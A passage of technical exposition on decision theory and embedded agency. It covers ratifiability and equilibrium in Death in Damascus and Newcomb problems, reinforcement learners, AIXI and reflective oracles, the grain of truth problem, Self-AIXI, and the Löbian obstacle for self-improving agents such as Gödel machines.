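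Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, makes equilibrium a requirement of rationality. In his example, which he takes from Andy Egan, Johnny can push a button that kills psychopaths. Pushing is worth 10 if he is not one and −100 if he is, and not pushing is worth 0. Johnny thinks he is probably no psychopath, but 90% of the people who would push are. If p is his probability of pushing, his probability of being a psychopath is 0.9p, and pushing is worth 10 − 99p. Deliberation therefore stops at p = 10/99, or about 10%. (Arntzenius prints 1/11, but at that value pushing is still worth 1.)

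At equilibrium the options are tied, so the theory does not determine whether Johnny should push. Arntzenius accepts that his version of decision theory evaluates the agent's probabilities, not its acts, which he calls "odd, to say the least". Armendt says the agent may simply pick one. Others think deliberation should end in the choice of an option. Plommer (2015) argues in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* that Arntzenius's solution often depends on an incorrect calculation of expected utility.

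A tie can also make the man in Damascus look safer than he is. At p = one half, he values each city at 5, as if he had an even chance of surviving. He does have that chance if an unpredictable coin makes the choice. But if p only expresses his uncertainty and the predictions are perfect, the book names whichever city he ends up in, and he is certain to die.

### Several stable beliefs

Other problems have too many equilibria. Skyrms describes a nice demon who predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges a reward for that act. The agent gets 1 if the demon correctly predicts act 1, 2 if it correctly predicts act 2, and nothing if the prediction is wrong. If p is the probability of act 1, act 1 is worth p and act 2 is worth 2 × (1 − p). Both acts are ratifiable, so p = 1 and p = 0 are equilibria, and so is p = 2/3, where the two values are equal.

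The act an agent settles on depends on the probability p it starts with. An agent that starts at p = 0.9 values act 1 at 0.9 and act 2 at 0.2, becomes more and more confident that it will take act 1, and receives a payoff of 1. An agent that starts anywhere below 2/3 ends up taking act 2 and receives 2, but neither agent has made a mistake by the theory's standards.

Arntzenius adds that an ideally rational agent is always in an equilibrium with the highest utility. This rule selects act 2, but it is not clear that a causal decision theorist is justified in using it. At p = 0.9 she believes that the demon has very probably already arranged the reward for act 1. To prefer the other equilibrium, she must evaluate its payoff as though the demon's prediction would change if she did. If she may do that here, it is hard to see why she may not do the same in Newcomb's problem and take one box.

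J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett have proposed measuring how ratifiable an option A is by U(A | A) − U(B | A), and choosing the option with the highest score. Act 1 scores 1 and act 2 scores 2, so their rule also recommends act 2. When neither option is ratifiable, the rule recommends the one the agent would regret less. In Damascus, if leaving lowers the man's utility by 1, staying scores −9 and leaving −11, so the rule tells him to stay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Spencer objects that the rule sometimes forbids an option that the agent is going to take and that has better prospects than any other, given that the agent will take it. The entry says that how to choose when several options are ratifiable, or when none are, is still an open problem.

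### When a balanced probability exists

Arntzenius uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that deliberation has at least one equilibrium. The theorem covers continuous rules that send each point of a region to a point of the same region. A rule is continuous if a small change in the starting point makes only a small change in the result. The region must be finite in extent, include its own boundary, and contain the straight line between any two of its points. Every such rule leaves at least one point unchanged. For a single probability p, a graph of the new p against the old p fits inside a square. The curve runs unbroken from the left side to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where the new p equals the old p.

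An agent that switches completely to the better option does not follow a continuous rule. In Damascus, its best response is to stay if p is below one half and to leave if p is above one half, so the graph jumps over the diagonal. Kakutani's theorem covers this case by letting the rule return a set of points. Each set must be non-empty and contain the line between any two of its members, and a limit of best responses must itself be a best response. Some point then belongs to its own set. At p = one half, both cities are equally good, so every way of randomising between them is a best response. These mixtures fill the gap in the graph, and the diagonal passes through it. If the agent can't randomise, the set contains only 0 and 1, and the gap remains. (Reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs' output probabilities, rely on randomisation in the same way.)

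The world must also respond continuously. Suppose Death goes to Damascus whenever p is at least one half and to Aleppo otherwise. The man then always has a reason to prefer the city he is less likely to choose, or Aleppo if p is exactly one half, so no p is balanced. Arntzenius thinks the laws of nature rule out such predictors because those laws appear to be continuous. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) give a more practical reason in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Even a predictor with an agent's source code may be unable to extract its exact probabilities, and would have to estimate them by running the code many times. If Death runs the man's program 101 times and goes to the city it chooses more often, p = one half is balanced again. This defence is weaker if the program plainly states the probability, as in "stay with probability 0.5".

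### Should a deliberating agent predict itself?

The philosopher Isaac Levi would reject the equation for p. He holds that "deliberation crowds out prediction", meaning that an agent has no degree of belief about what it will do while it is still deciding. One argument for this is that degrees of belief are usually measured by the bets a person would accept, but a bet on the person's own action changes what it is meant to measure. For example, someone who stands to win $1,000 if he goes to Aleppo has a new reason to go.

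James Joyce replies that this is a fault in the measuring instrument. A thermometer can warm the liquid it measures, but the liquid still had a temperature before. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rebuts many of the arguments for Levi's thesis, and *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) answers that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis.

If Levi is right, gradual deliberation has no probability to revise, but much of the problem remains. Ratifiability depends only on what the agent would believe if it learned its choice, so the man can still work out that neither city passes the test. And p can also be the frequency with which a program like him stays in Damascus, which Death can estimate whether or not the program has a view about it.

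### What source code adds

Suppose the man is a program that obtains its complete text by quining. It cannot find p by running that text, because the run would never halt, just as the program for A() = 1 − A() never halts. A proof would not help either. If the program proved that it would stay, it would leave, and the proof would be wrong. It still has to solve 10 × (1 − p) = 10 × p, as a man without source code does, because the equation depends only on the payoffs and the predictor.

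Some texts do reveal p. A program that reads "stay with probability 0.7" in its own code can calculate that Damascus is worth 3 and Aleppo 7. Its belief about itself is correct, but it has reason to abandon its policy. To remove that reason, a designer must write 0.5 instead, which she gets from the equation.

Complete self-knowledge can even leave a decision problem without a solution. Skyrms proves that an agent that knows it will maximise expected utility, and knows how it will break ties, must be certain of choosing a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, it must therefore be certain from the outset that it will take both boxes. He also considers a mean demon that predicts the agent's act. The agent loses 50 if it does act 1 as predicted, 100 if it does act 2 as predicted, and nothing if the prediction is wrong. Neither act is ratifiable, so no consistent beliefs satisfy the assumptions.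 If the agent does not know how it will break ties, the only consistent belief gives act 1 a probability of 2/3.

A deterministic program that uses a quine to obtain its own source code can read its rule for breaking ties. If the program in Damascus reaches p = one half and then reads that it goes to Aleppo in a tie, p drops to 0 and there is no longer a tie. The program can stay at one half if ties are broken by a coin it cannot predict, or if it has not yet worked out what its code implies.

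### Programs that learn by trial and error

Bell and colleagues asked where a learning program ends up if nobody solves the equation for it. In their Newcomblike decision processes, rewards and later states can depend on the agent's policy (the probability of each action in each state) as well as on its action. In their example, a self-driving car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days has fewer accidents on those days. But if other drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they cut in front of it, and it loses time and some of the safety benefit.

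The programs they study are value-based reinforcement learners. Such a learner estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state from experience, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes explores the others. In their version of Newcomb's problem, with q as the learner's probability of taking one box, the average rewards are

```
one box      10 × q
two boxes    10 × q + 5
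```

A learner that always takes one box earns 10, and one that always takes both earns 5. At any given q, however, taking both earns 5 more than taking one. The learner's estimates can reflect only this difference, so if it settles on a policy, that policy will be to take both.

Bell and colleagues' general theorem covers learners that explore less and less, so that in the long run they almost always take an action whose estimated value is close to the highest. It also assumes that if the learner's policy converges, its estimates become accurate for the limiting policy. Under these assumptions, any policy the learner converges to is ratifiable in every state it visits infinitely often. Otherwise, some action would be better under the limiting policy than one the learner still takes, and once its estimates reflected this, the learner would change its policy. Standard methods such as Q-learning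 meet the accuracy condition in continuous environments if they try every action infinitely often and adjust their estimates at suitable rates.

This result need not hold for a learner that stops exploring. Such a learner only has to value the actions it still takes equally, so it can settle on any policy that always takes the same action. It can keep one-boxing, for example, because it no longer finds out what taking both boxes would pay.

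Bell and colleagues also use Kakutani's theorem to prove that every continuous environment of this type has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach one. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common type of learner, ε-greedy, takes the action it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε and explores otherwise. As ε shrinks, it always strongly favours one city, so its policy cannot converge.

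Softmax learners mix more smoothly, giving similar probabilities to actions with similar estimates. As a "temperature" parameter falls over time, they increasingly favor the actions with higher estimates. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of Death in Damascus in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The ratifiable policy, staying with probability 1/3, is also the best policy, and the learners reliably found it when the temperature fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a three-action problem whose only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A softmax learner close to that mixture tends to move away from it, and Bell and colleagues proved that the learner's policy almost surely never converges.

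A simpler problem seems to have the same effect. The learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the same probabilities, scoring 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. In the experiments, softmax learners failed to settle and ε-greedy learners cycled between the three moves, taking longer each time, though Bell and colleagues could not prove that the cycling goes on forever. Settling on equal probabilities would not help much, since that averages −3. A learner that always played rock would draw every game and average 0, but that policy is not ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock.

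A learner could avoid this by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but say it remains to be seen whether it is practical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an infra-Bayesian agent for small Newcomb-like problems with a single state.

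## Can an ideal agent such as AIXI include itself in its model of the world?

The learners that Bell and colleagues studied know nothing about an action until they have tried it. AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is an idealised learner that starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis. An environment takes the history so far and the agent's latest action, and returns an observation and a reward, possibly at random. AIXI follows the policy π that maximises

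```
Σ  2^(-K(ν)) × V(π, ν)        summed over all computable environments ν
```

V(π, ν) is the expected total reward of π in ν, with later rewards counting for less, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. An environment with a 10-bit program has weight 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight. The formula has no separate rule for learning because it ranks whole policies, and the best ones respond to what they observe. (The full sum also includes programs that may stop producing output, since no program can list exactly those that never do.)

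AIXI does not appear on the right-hand side, so the definition is not circular. But this is only because AIXI is outside every environment it considers, as Alexei is outside his video game. AIXI can learn to predict any computable sequence of bits. Suppose a program P could do the same. Another program could then run P, find which next bit P gives the higher probability, and output the other one. That sequence is computable, yet P would be wrong at every step. So no program can predict as well as AIXI does, and AIXI itself is not computable. A program that simulated a world containing AIXI would have to compute what AIXI does, so no such world is among AIXI's hypotheses.

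Quining cannot solve this problem because no program computes AIXI, so there is no source code to reproduce. An environment can contain AIXI's one-line definition, but it still cannot compute the actions that the definition specifies.

### Two agents that model each other

Suppose two AIXI agents play a game with each other. The second agent is part of the first agent's environment. That environment is not computable, so the first agent gives it probability zero and is not guaranteed to learn to predict its opponent.

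In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who know the game, repeat it forever, and always choose a best response to their beliefs about each other. They showed that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium if every player's beliefs give some positive probability to what the others actually do. They called this positive probability a grain of truth. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses of players who believe that everyone's policy is in the class.

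It is easy to find a small class of policies that contains the best responses to its own members. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each policy in the class cooperates until a fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes that the opponent follows one of these policies should cooperate until a defection seems close enough and then defect forever, which is also a policy in the class. If we add tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

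Adding the missing policy leaves another one missing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens. Once player 2 considers player 1's best response possible, player 2's beliefs change, and so does its best response. Player 1 must then add that policy, which changes player 1's best response again. A solution has to be a fixed point of this process, a class that already contains the best responses to beliefs about its policies.

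More computing power does not help either. A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but the opponent also has a halting oracle, and the oracle cannot answer questions about programs that use it. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) therefore designed an oracle that answers questions about programs with access to that same oracle.

### What a reflective oracle must answer

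A reflective oracle O takes the text of a program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M may toss coins and consult O. If M is certain to halt and return 0 or 1, the oracle must answer as follows:

```
1          if M returns 1 with probability greater than p
0          if M returns 1 with probability less than p
0 or 1     if M returns 1 with probability exactly p
```

When the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Repeated questions get independent answers. A program can find another program's probability as precisely as it likes by comparing it with 1/2, then with 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. It can never confirm that the probability is exactly p, because an answer at the threshold looks the same as an answer on either side of it.

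The oracle must also handle programs that may never halt. Suppose M returns 1 with probability 0.3, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must then answer 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues' oracle uses some number from 0.3 to 0.5 and answers as if M returned 1 with that probability. In effect, it divides the 0.2 probability that M never halts between the two outputs.

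The obvious threat to such a device is a program that asks what it will do and then does the opposite:

```
M():
    return 1 - O(M, 1/2)
```

Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to this question, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − r. If 1 − r were greater than one half, the oracle would always answer 1, so r would be 1 and M would never return 1. If 1 − r were less than one half, the oracle would always answer 0, and M would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so r must be one half for every reflective oracle, and M returns 1 half the time. If the threshold were 0.7 instead, the same argument would show that M returns 1 with probability 0.7.

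M uses quining to obtain its own text, which it must include in its query to the oracle. It queries the oracle once and halts, unlike the program for A() = 1 − A(), which ran itself forever. Quining solves the reference problem, and the oracle solves the other two by returning an answer that agrees with what M does after it receives that answer.

### Why such an oracle exists

One fair coin toss takes care of this M, but the oracle must answer every question about every program consistently, and the programs may ask about each other. To prove that this is possible, Fallenstein and colleagues imagine an infinite table with two kinds of entry. The entry query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a question, and eval(M) is a guess at the probability that M returns 1. They treat a half-finished run as a program in its own right, so each unfinished run has an entry as well. The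 following rules turn any table into a new one:

```
query(M, p) becomes     1                        if eval(M) > p
                        0                        if eval(M) < p
                        any number from 0 to 1   if eval(M) = p

eval(M) becomes, if M's first step is
    an ordinary step    eval of the rest of the run
    a coin toss         the average of eval over the two ways to go on
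    a question to O     the same average, weighted by the query entry
    to halt             the output, 0 or 1
```

If the rules can leave a table unchanged, its query entries describe a reflective oracle. Such a table exists by an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, the theorem used earlier to show that the man in Damascus has a balanced probability. As in that case, the theorem requires that every mixture be allowed in a tie, so the oracle may randomize its answer with any probability when eval(M) = p.

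The value of eval(M) in the unchanged table must also be correct, not just consistent with the other entries. Fallenstein and colleagues prove this by induction on running time. They show that eval(M) is at least the probability that M returns 1 and at most the probability that M does not return 0. If M always halts, these probabilities are equal, so eval(M) is exact. The proof gives no method for finding the table.

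### Deciding with a single question

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u(0) and u(1) lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a program that returns 1 with probability

```
(u(1) - u(0) + 1) / 2
```

The probability that E returns 1 is greater than one half exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent can return O(E, 1/2). In an example from Fallenstein and colleagues, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If we count $100 as a utility of 1, E returns 1 with probability 0.475. The oracle therefore returns 0, and the agent takes the $20.

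E calculates the utilities by simulating the world with each action. The world may contain other agents of this kind, but each of them also asks the oracle only one question, so the simulation halts. Each agent's program refers to the source code of the others, which refers back to it, and the recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' choices form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions as a reflective oracle must. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two pennies show the same side and the other wins if they differ, both agents play heads half the time, and all their randomness comes from the oracle.

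These agents follow causal decision theory, because E changes only the agent's own action. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's copy of the agent keeps running its original program during the simulation, so taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more than taking one. Two copies of the agent in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma both defect, whichever reflective oracle they use. The oracle lets an agent find out what its copy does, but the agent's decision theory determines whether it treats the copy's action as depending on its own.

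### A class that contains its own best agents

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. They fix one oracle and take as their class of hypotheses all the environments that programs with access to it can produce. The oracle fills in what non-halting programs leave out, so every such program yields a proper environment. They then show that a weighted mixture of all these environments also belongs to the class, and that a program with the oracle can compute a best policy for any environment in the class by comparing actions in the way just described. The counterpart of AIXI for this class is therefore an ordinary program with access to an oracle. It has a program text again, and its hypotheses include environments that contain it.

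The program that defeated every computable predictor can be changed to query the oracle. The new version checks whether the mixture gives the next bit more than an even chance of being 1, and outputs the opposite of the answer. It outputs 0 whenever the forecast is above one half and 1 whenever the forecast is below, so each such forecast is off by more than one half. This program is on the list, so the mixture learns to predict it and can make errors that large only finitely often. The forecasts must therefore end up at exactly one half, and the program then behaves like a fair coin.

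This class can be approximated. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable, which means that a program can make a series of guesses at each answer that converges to the right one, though nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. The program searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle of level k answers the first k questions on a fixed list, with its probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2^k. To test it, the program runs the machines in those questions for k steps and checks that their outputs so far don't contradict the answers. It then tries to extend the partial oracle to level k + 1, and backtracks if no extension passes. Each level has finitely many options, and some branch of the search goes on forever because a reflective oracle exists, so the program eventually stops revising each level.

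Leike and colleagues deduce that no single program can decide whether programs halt using whichever reflective oracle it is given. If one could, it would work with the limit-computable oracle. A program could then calculate that oracle's answer to a question about itself, instead of querying the oracle, and do the opposite with certainty. No reflective oracle can answer consistently about such a program.

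Having a grain of truth does not guarantee good play if the agents don't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who are playing matching pennies without knowing it. Agent 1, who wins when the pennies match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while Agent 2 always plays heads. Agent 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and Agent 2 wins one third, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Each starts out strongly believing that any departure from its routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine earns some reward, trying anything else seems too risky, so neither agent discovers its mistake. An agent avoids this problem if it uses Thompson sampling. It draws an environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. If all the agents do this, the probability that each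 is playing almost a best response tends to 1, even if none of them knew the game at the start.

### How the mixture refers to itself

The 2016 article concentrated on unknown games. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem about players who know the game and never experiment for its own sake. Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor worked on both articles. The 2025 article proves that if such players have suitable beliefs about a class of policies defined by a reflective oracle, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

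To state those beliefs, Wyeth and colleagues need a single policy Q in the class that gives every other policy in it some weight. The weights in AIXI's prior add up to less than 1, and no program can compute their sum exactly, so one can't simply scale them up. Wyeth and colleagues instead let Q choose the action a with probability

```
Σ  w(π) × π(past actions) × π(a)  /  Q(past actions)
π
```

Here w(π) is the weight of policy π, π(past actions) is the probability that π would have taken the actions so far, and π(a) is the probability that π takes action a next. The denominator is the probability that Q itself would have taken those past actions, so Q's program must compute Q's own action probabilities. Instead of running itself, the program obtains its own text by quining and queries the oracle about that text, halving the range of possible values with each query. This is not circular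 because the probability of the next action depends only on probabilities for earlier ones. If some probability is left over, the oracle assigns it to the actions.

These results have to be reconciled with older proofs that such players cannot exist. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that players cannot learn an equilibrium like the one in matching pennies if someone adds a tiny random amount to each payoff. A rational player randomises only between actions of exactly equal value, and the random amounts almost surely break every tie. The players then act predictably and can exploit each other once they learn to predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so does not allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. They add that the oracle decides how to complete programs that may not halt, and can thereby shift the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly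 equal in value. This answers the objection, but the equilibrium still depends on exact ties, which a player with only a good approximation to the oracle would almost never see.

### What a predictor gains by including itself

*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) gives a use for self-inclusion that involves no other agents. Solomonoff induction, the predictive part of AIXI, forecasts the next bit of a sequence by weighting programs by their length. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that the ordinary version can fail on a kind of sequence that one would expect a universal predictor to partly learn: every even-numbered bit repeats the one before, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits, and found a sequence on which it never becomes reliably confident about the even ones.

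Kusum proves that the mixture based on a reflective oracle always learns the pattern that each even bit repeats the bit before it. The proof compares the mixture with a hypothesis that repeats the last bit at even positions and copies the mixture's own forecasts at odd ones. The two differ only at even positions, where the hypothesis is always right. The mixture can do only a limited amount worse overall than any hypothesis in its class, so its forecasts for the even bits must approach certainty. The hypothesis uses the mixture's forecasts, so it belongs to the class only because the mixture does.

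The result extends to any computable rule that confines the probability of the next bit to a range, which may change from one bit to the next. Kosoy had earlier studied partial models of this kind, which, like the beliefs of an infra-Bayesian agent, are sets of probability distributions. Kusum also bounds the errors. If the rule takes k bits to describe, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than ε is at most

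```
(k + C) × ln 2 / (2ε²)
```

where C is a constant that does not depend on the rule. If k + C is 100, for example, fewer than 3,500 forecasts are expected to miss by more than 0.1, however long the sequence is. The theorem concerns prediction only. An agent that learns such a rule still needs a way to choose its actions.

### Self-AIXI

AIXI chooses an action on the assumption that it will act optimally from then on, so it has to search through its possible futures. With two actions per step, a plan for 20 steps already has over a million possible sequences of actions. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions instead of planning them:

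```
AIXI         takes the action with the highest value
             if it acts optimally from then on
Self-AIXI    takes the action with the highest value
             if it acts from then on as it predicts it will
```

Self-AIXI has a mixture of policies that it might be following, and it learns which one fits by observing its own actions, not by reading its source code. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people are in much the same position, since we make plans without knowing which policy we will follow.

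An agent that predicts its own actions poorly can lose reward. Suppose an agent can turn right for a reward of 6, or turn left and then choose between 10 and nothing. AIXI turns left and takes the 10. If Self-AIXI assigns only a 50% probability to choosing the 10, it values turning left at 5 and turns right. Its prediction is wrong, because it would certainly take the 10 if it turned left. But it won't learn this from experience if it keeps turning right.

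Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's, but Wyeth and colleagues found gaps in the argument. It assumes that Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class of policies the agent considers for itself, but Catt and colleagues constructed no such class. This is a grain of truth problem with one player. Reflective oracles provide a suitable class. Wyeth and colleagues showed that it contains Self-AIXI's policy if the agent's predictions of itself and its model of the environment both use the oracle. The argument also requires Self-AIXI to be "reasonable off-policy", a technical condition that, according to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown to hold for any choice of policies and environments.

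### Hypotheses about whole universes

Self-AIXI predicts its actions and its environment separately, so it learns nothing about other agents from what it learns about itself. Meulemans and colleagues instead give an agent hypotheses about whole universes. Each hypothesis describes the agent and its surroundings together and assigns joint probabilities to the agent's actions and observations. Their "embedded Bayesian agent" has a prior over these universes and updates it on its own actions as well as its observations. Its actions can therefore be evidence about other agents. For example, if two AI systems come from the same base model, each can expect the other to behave as it does in similar situations.

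This leads the agent to evidential decision theory. Let it play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and let q be its probability that the other player will do the same as it does:

```
cooperate    2 × q
defect       1 × q  +  3 × (1 - q)
```

Cooperating is better if q is greater than 3/4. With an exact copy, q is 1, so the agent cooperates, whereas two of the causal agents of Fallenstein and colleagues would defect against each other. An embedded Bayesian agent has to estimate q from its model of the universe because, unlike the players in a program game, it cannot read any player's program, including its own.

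Meulemans and colleagues link agents through the prior, without assuming that the agents are alike. Their framework, MUPI, uses a version of AIXI's prior that gives more weight to universes with shorter programs. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter program than one with two unrelated agents, because the description of one helps to describe the other. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this prior the agent's policy always carries some information about the environment. This answers the complaint that evidential reasoners imagine connections where there are none, but they don't show how much information the policy carries. A prior that puts q at 0.6 also links the two agents, yet an agent with that prior defects.

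Meulemans and colleagues define two equilibrium concepts for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response given its own beliefs about the universe, including its beliefs about itself and its similarity to others. In an embedded equilibrium, each policy is a best response given how similar the agents really are. This second concept is meant to be the counterpart of Nash equilibrium, which applies to agents outside their environment. They prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but reaching an embedded equilibrium requires further conditions.

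The difference between the two matters because the agent never tries some actions. If it cooperates in every round, it never sees how the other player would have responded to a defection, so a mistaken belief in their similarity can last forever. Self-prediction also brings back the problem, seen with the $5 and $10 bills, of conditioning on an action the agent is sure it won't take. A prior over all computable universes gives every action some probability at first. But after cooperating for a thousand rounds, an agent may consider defection so improbable that its estimate of what would follow comes from untested hypotheses.

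The convergence proof again assumes a grain of truth, now for universes that contain the agent itself. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy this assumption with what they call a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor. They prove that such an inductor exists and offer it as an alternative to reflective oracles.

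### Which oracle?

A fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one consistent set of answers, but there may be many. The program that asks the oracle about itself and does the opposite leaves no choice. A program that does what the oracle says is different:

```
M():
    return O(M, 1/2)
```

This program may return 1 always, never, or half the time, since each behavior is consistent and occurs with some reflective oracle. The equation A() = A() was ambiguous in the same way, because any value of A() satisfies it. The program's behavior is settled only once a particular oracle has been chosen.

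When agents that use a reflective oracle play a game, the choice of oracle determines which Nash equilibrium they play. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, and crash otherwise. Both keeping left is a Nash equilibrium, as is both keeping right, but so is each driver tossing a fair coin, which causes a crash half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues show that for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not favour the safe equilibria.

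The drivers must also use the same oracle. If one driver's oracle selects "both left" and the other's selects "both right", they crash every time, even though each oracle is right about all the programs that consult it. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for players in general. They think the assumption makes more sense for an agent that predicts itself. More tentatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind, might share something similar.

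The choice of oracle also affects what the agents can know. Any probability distribution that an ordinary program can approximate to any desired precision is available with every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any other distributions are available with every oracle. Each distribution, even an uncomputable one, is available with some reflective oracle, because an oracle can assign any output probabilities to programs that never halt, and its answers about those programs can encode any information.

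## Can an agent that knows its own code trust its successors?

An agent that can rewrite its own program has to judge what the new program will do. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes an agent that may replace any part of its program, but only after proving that the replacement is an improvement.

### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two routines that share the computer's time. One interacts with the environment using any method the designer chooses, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the utility function and the machine's own initial program.

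The axioms about the program raise the reference problem because they are part of the program they describe. Schmidhuber's answer is in effect a quine, because software can include a program that prints the software. When a proof needs a fact about the initial program, such as "bits 7 to 9 of memory were 010 at the start", a routine generates that axiom.

The machine can also inspect itself with an instruction that copies the present contents of part of its memory into the current proof as a theorem. Unlike a quine, this instruction shows the program as it is after any rewrites. It skips values that change while the machine reads them, such as the pointer that marks the current instruction.

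The machine is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

```
utility if the machine switches to the new program at time t
    >  utility if it keeps the old program and goes on searching
```

The second line includes everything the old program might find later. Suppose one rewrite would add 5 to the machine's total reward, but the machine would find another that adds 8 if it waited a day. The target theorem is then false for the first rewrite, so the machine should wait. The first line includes everything the new program will do, including its own later rewrites. Schmidhuber concludes that a single proof covers all later self-changes that depend on this one, so nobody needs a separate theory of how to improve the improver.

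His optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but it needs the stronger assumption that they prove only truths, at least about utility. PA plus the statement that PA is inconsistent is a consistent theory, yet it proves something false, and a machine with axioms like that might prove a false target theorem.

The machine may also need to prove this itself. Schmidhuber describes a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof search, and thinks it may be easy to prove that this is worth the short delay. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if they are good, so the machine would have to prove that it can rely on proofs it has not found yet.

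### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 draft and called it the Löbian obstacle. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works through it for an agent much like a Gödel machine.

Their agent has a default action for each observation, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted routine may suggest another action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The proof must be in a fixed theory T, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default if it isn't. Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent does at least as well as its defaults.

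Now suppose the suggested action is to install a successor with the same design and the same theory T. The obvious argument for doing so is:

```
1.  On every observation, the successor either takes its default or has
    a proof in T that its action is at least as good as that default.
2.  If T proves that an action is at least as good, then it is.
3.  So the successor does at least as well as its defaults.
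4.  Following those defaults is at least as good as the agent's own default.
5.  So installing the successor is at least as good as the agent's own default.
```

Line 1 follows from the successor's source code, which the agent can read. Line 4 is an assumption about this particular successor. The problem is line 2, which states □C → C for every sentence C of the form "action a is at least as good as the successor's default." By Löb's theorem, T proves □C → C only if it also proves C. To prove line 2 in general, T would therefore have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst possible choice on every observation.

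If the agent knew what the successor would do on each observation, it could check those actions one by one and wouldn't need line 2. But there is little point in building a smarter successor if the agent can already work out everything the successor would do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. They call this requirement the Vingean principle.

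The agent can refer to its own source code, to its successor's and to T, so none of this is a failure of self-reference. The diagonal lemma lets a designer write a theory with an axiom stating that everything the theory proves is true. But such a theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. The agent can use quining to work out exactly how its successor will search for proofs and act on them, but quining doesn't establish that what the successor proves will be true.

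Fallenstein and Soares also show that full trust would be dangerous. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or wait and face the same choice at the next step with the same source code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so it is fine to wait. The agent reasons the same way at every step and never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses ZFC cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it falls back on its default, which in this example is to press the button. Any way around the obstacle has to avoid this paradox.

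### Trusting a different theory

The simplest remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T0 be ZFC, and let each later theory Tn+1 be Tn plus axioms stating that whatever Tn proves is true. An agent that uses T7 can prove line 2 for a successor that uses T6. Fallenstein and Soares note that all these theories are consistent if ZFC plus a common assumption about very large infinite sets is consistent. But after seven rewrites, the agent's descendants reach T0 and can no longer justify another rewrite.

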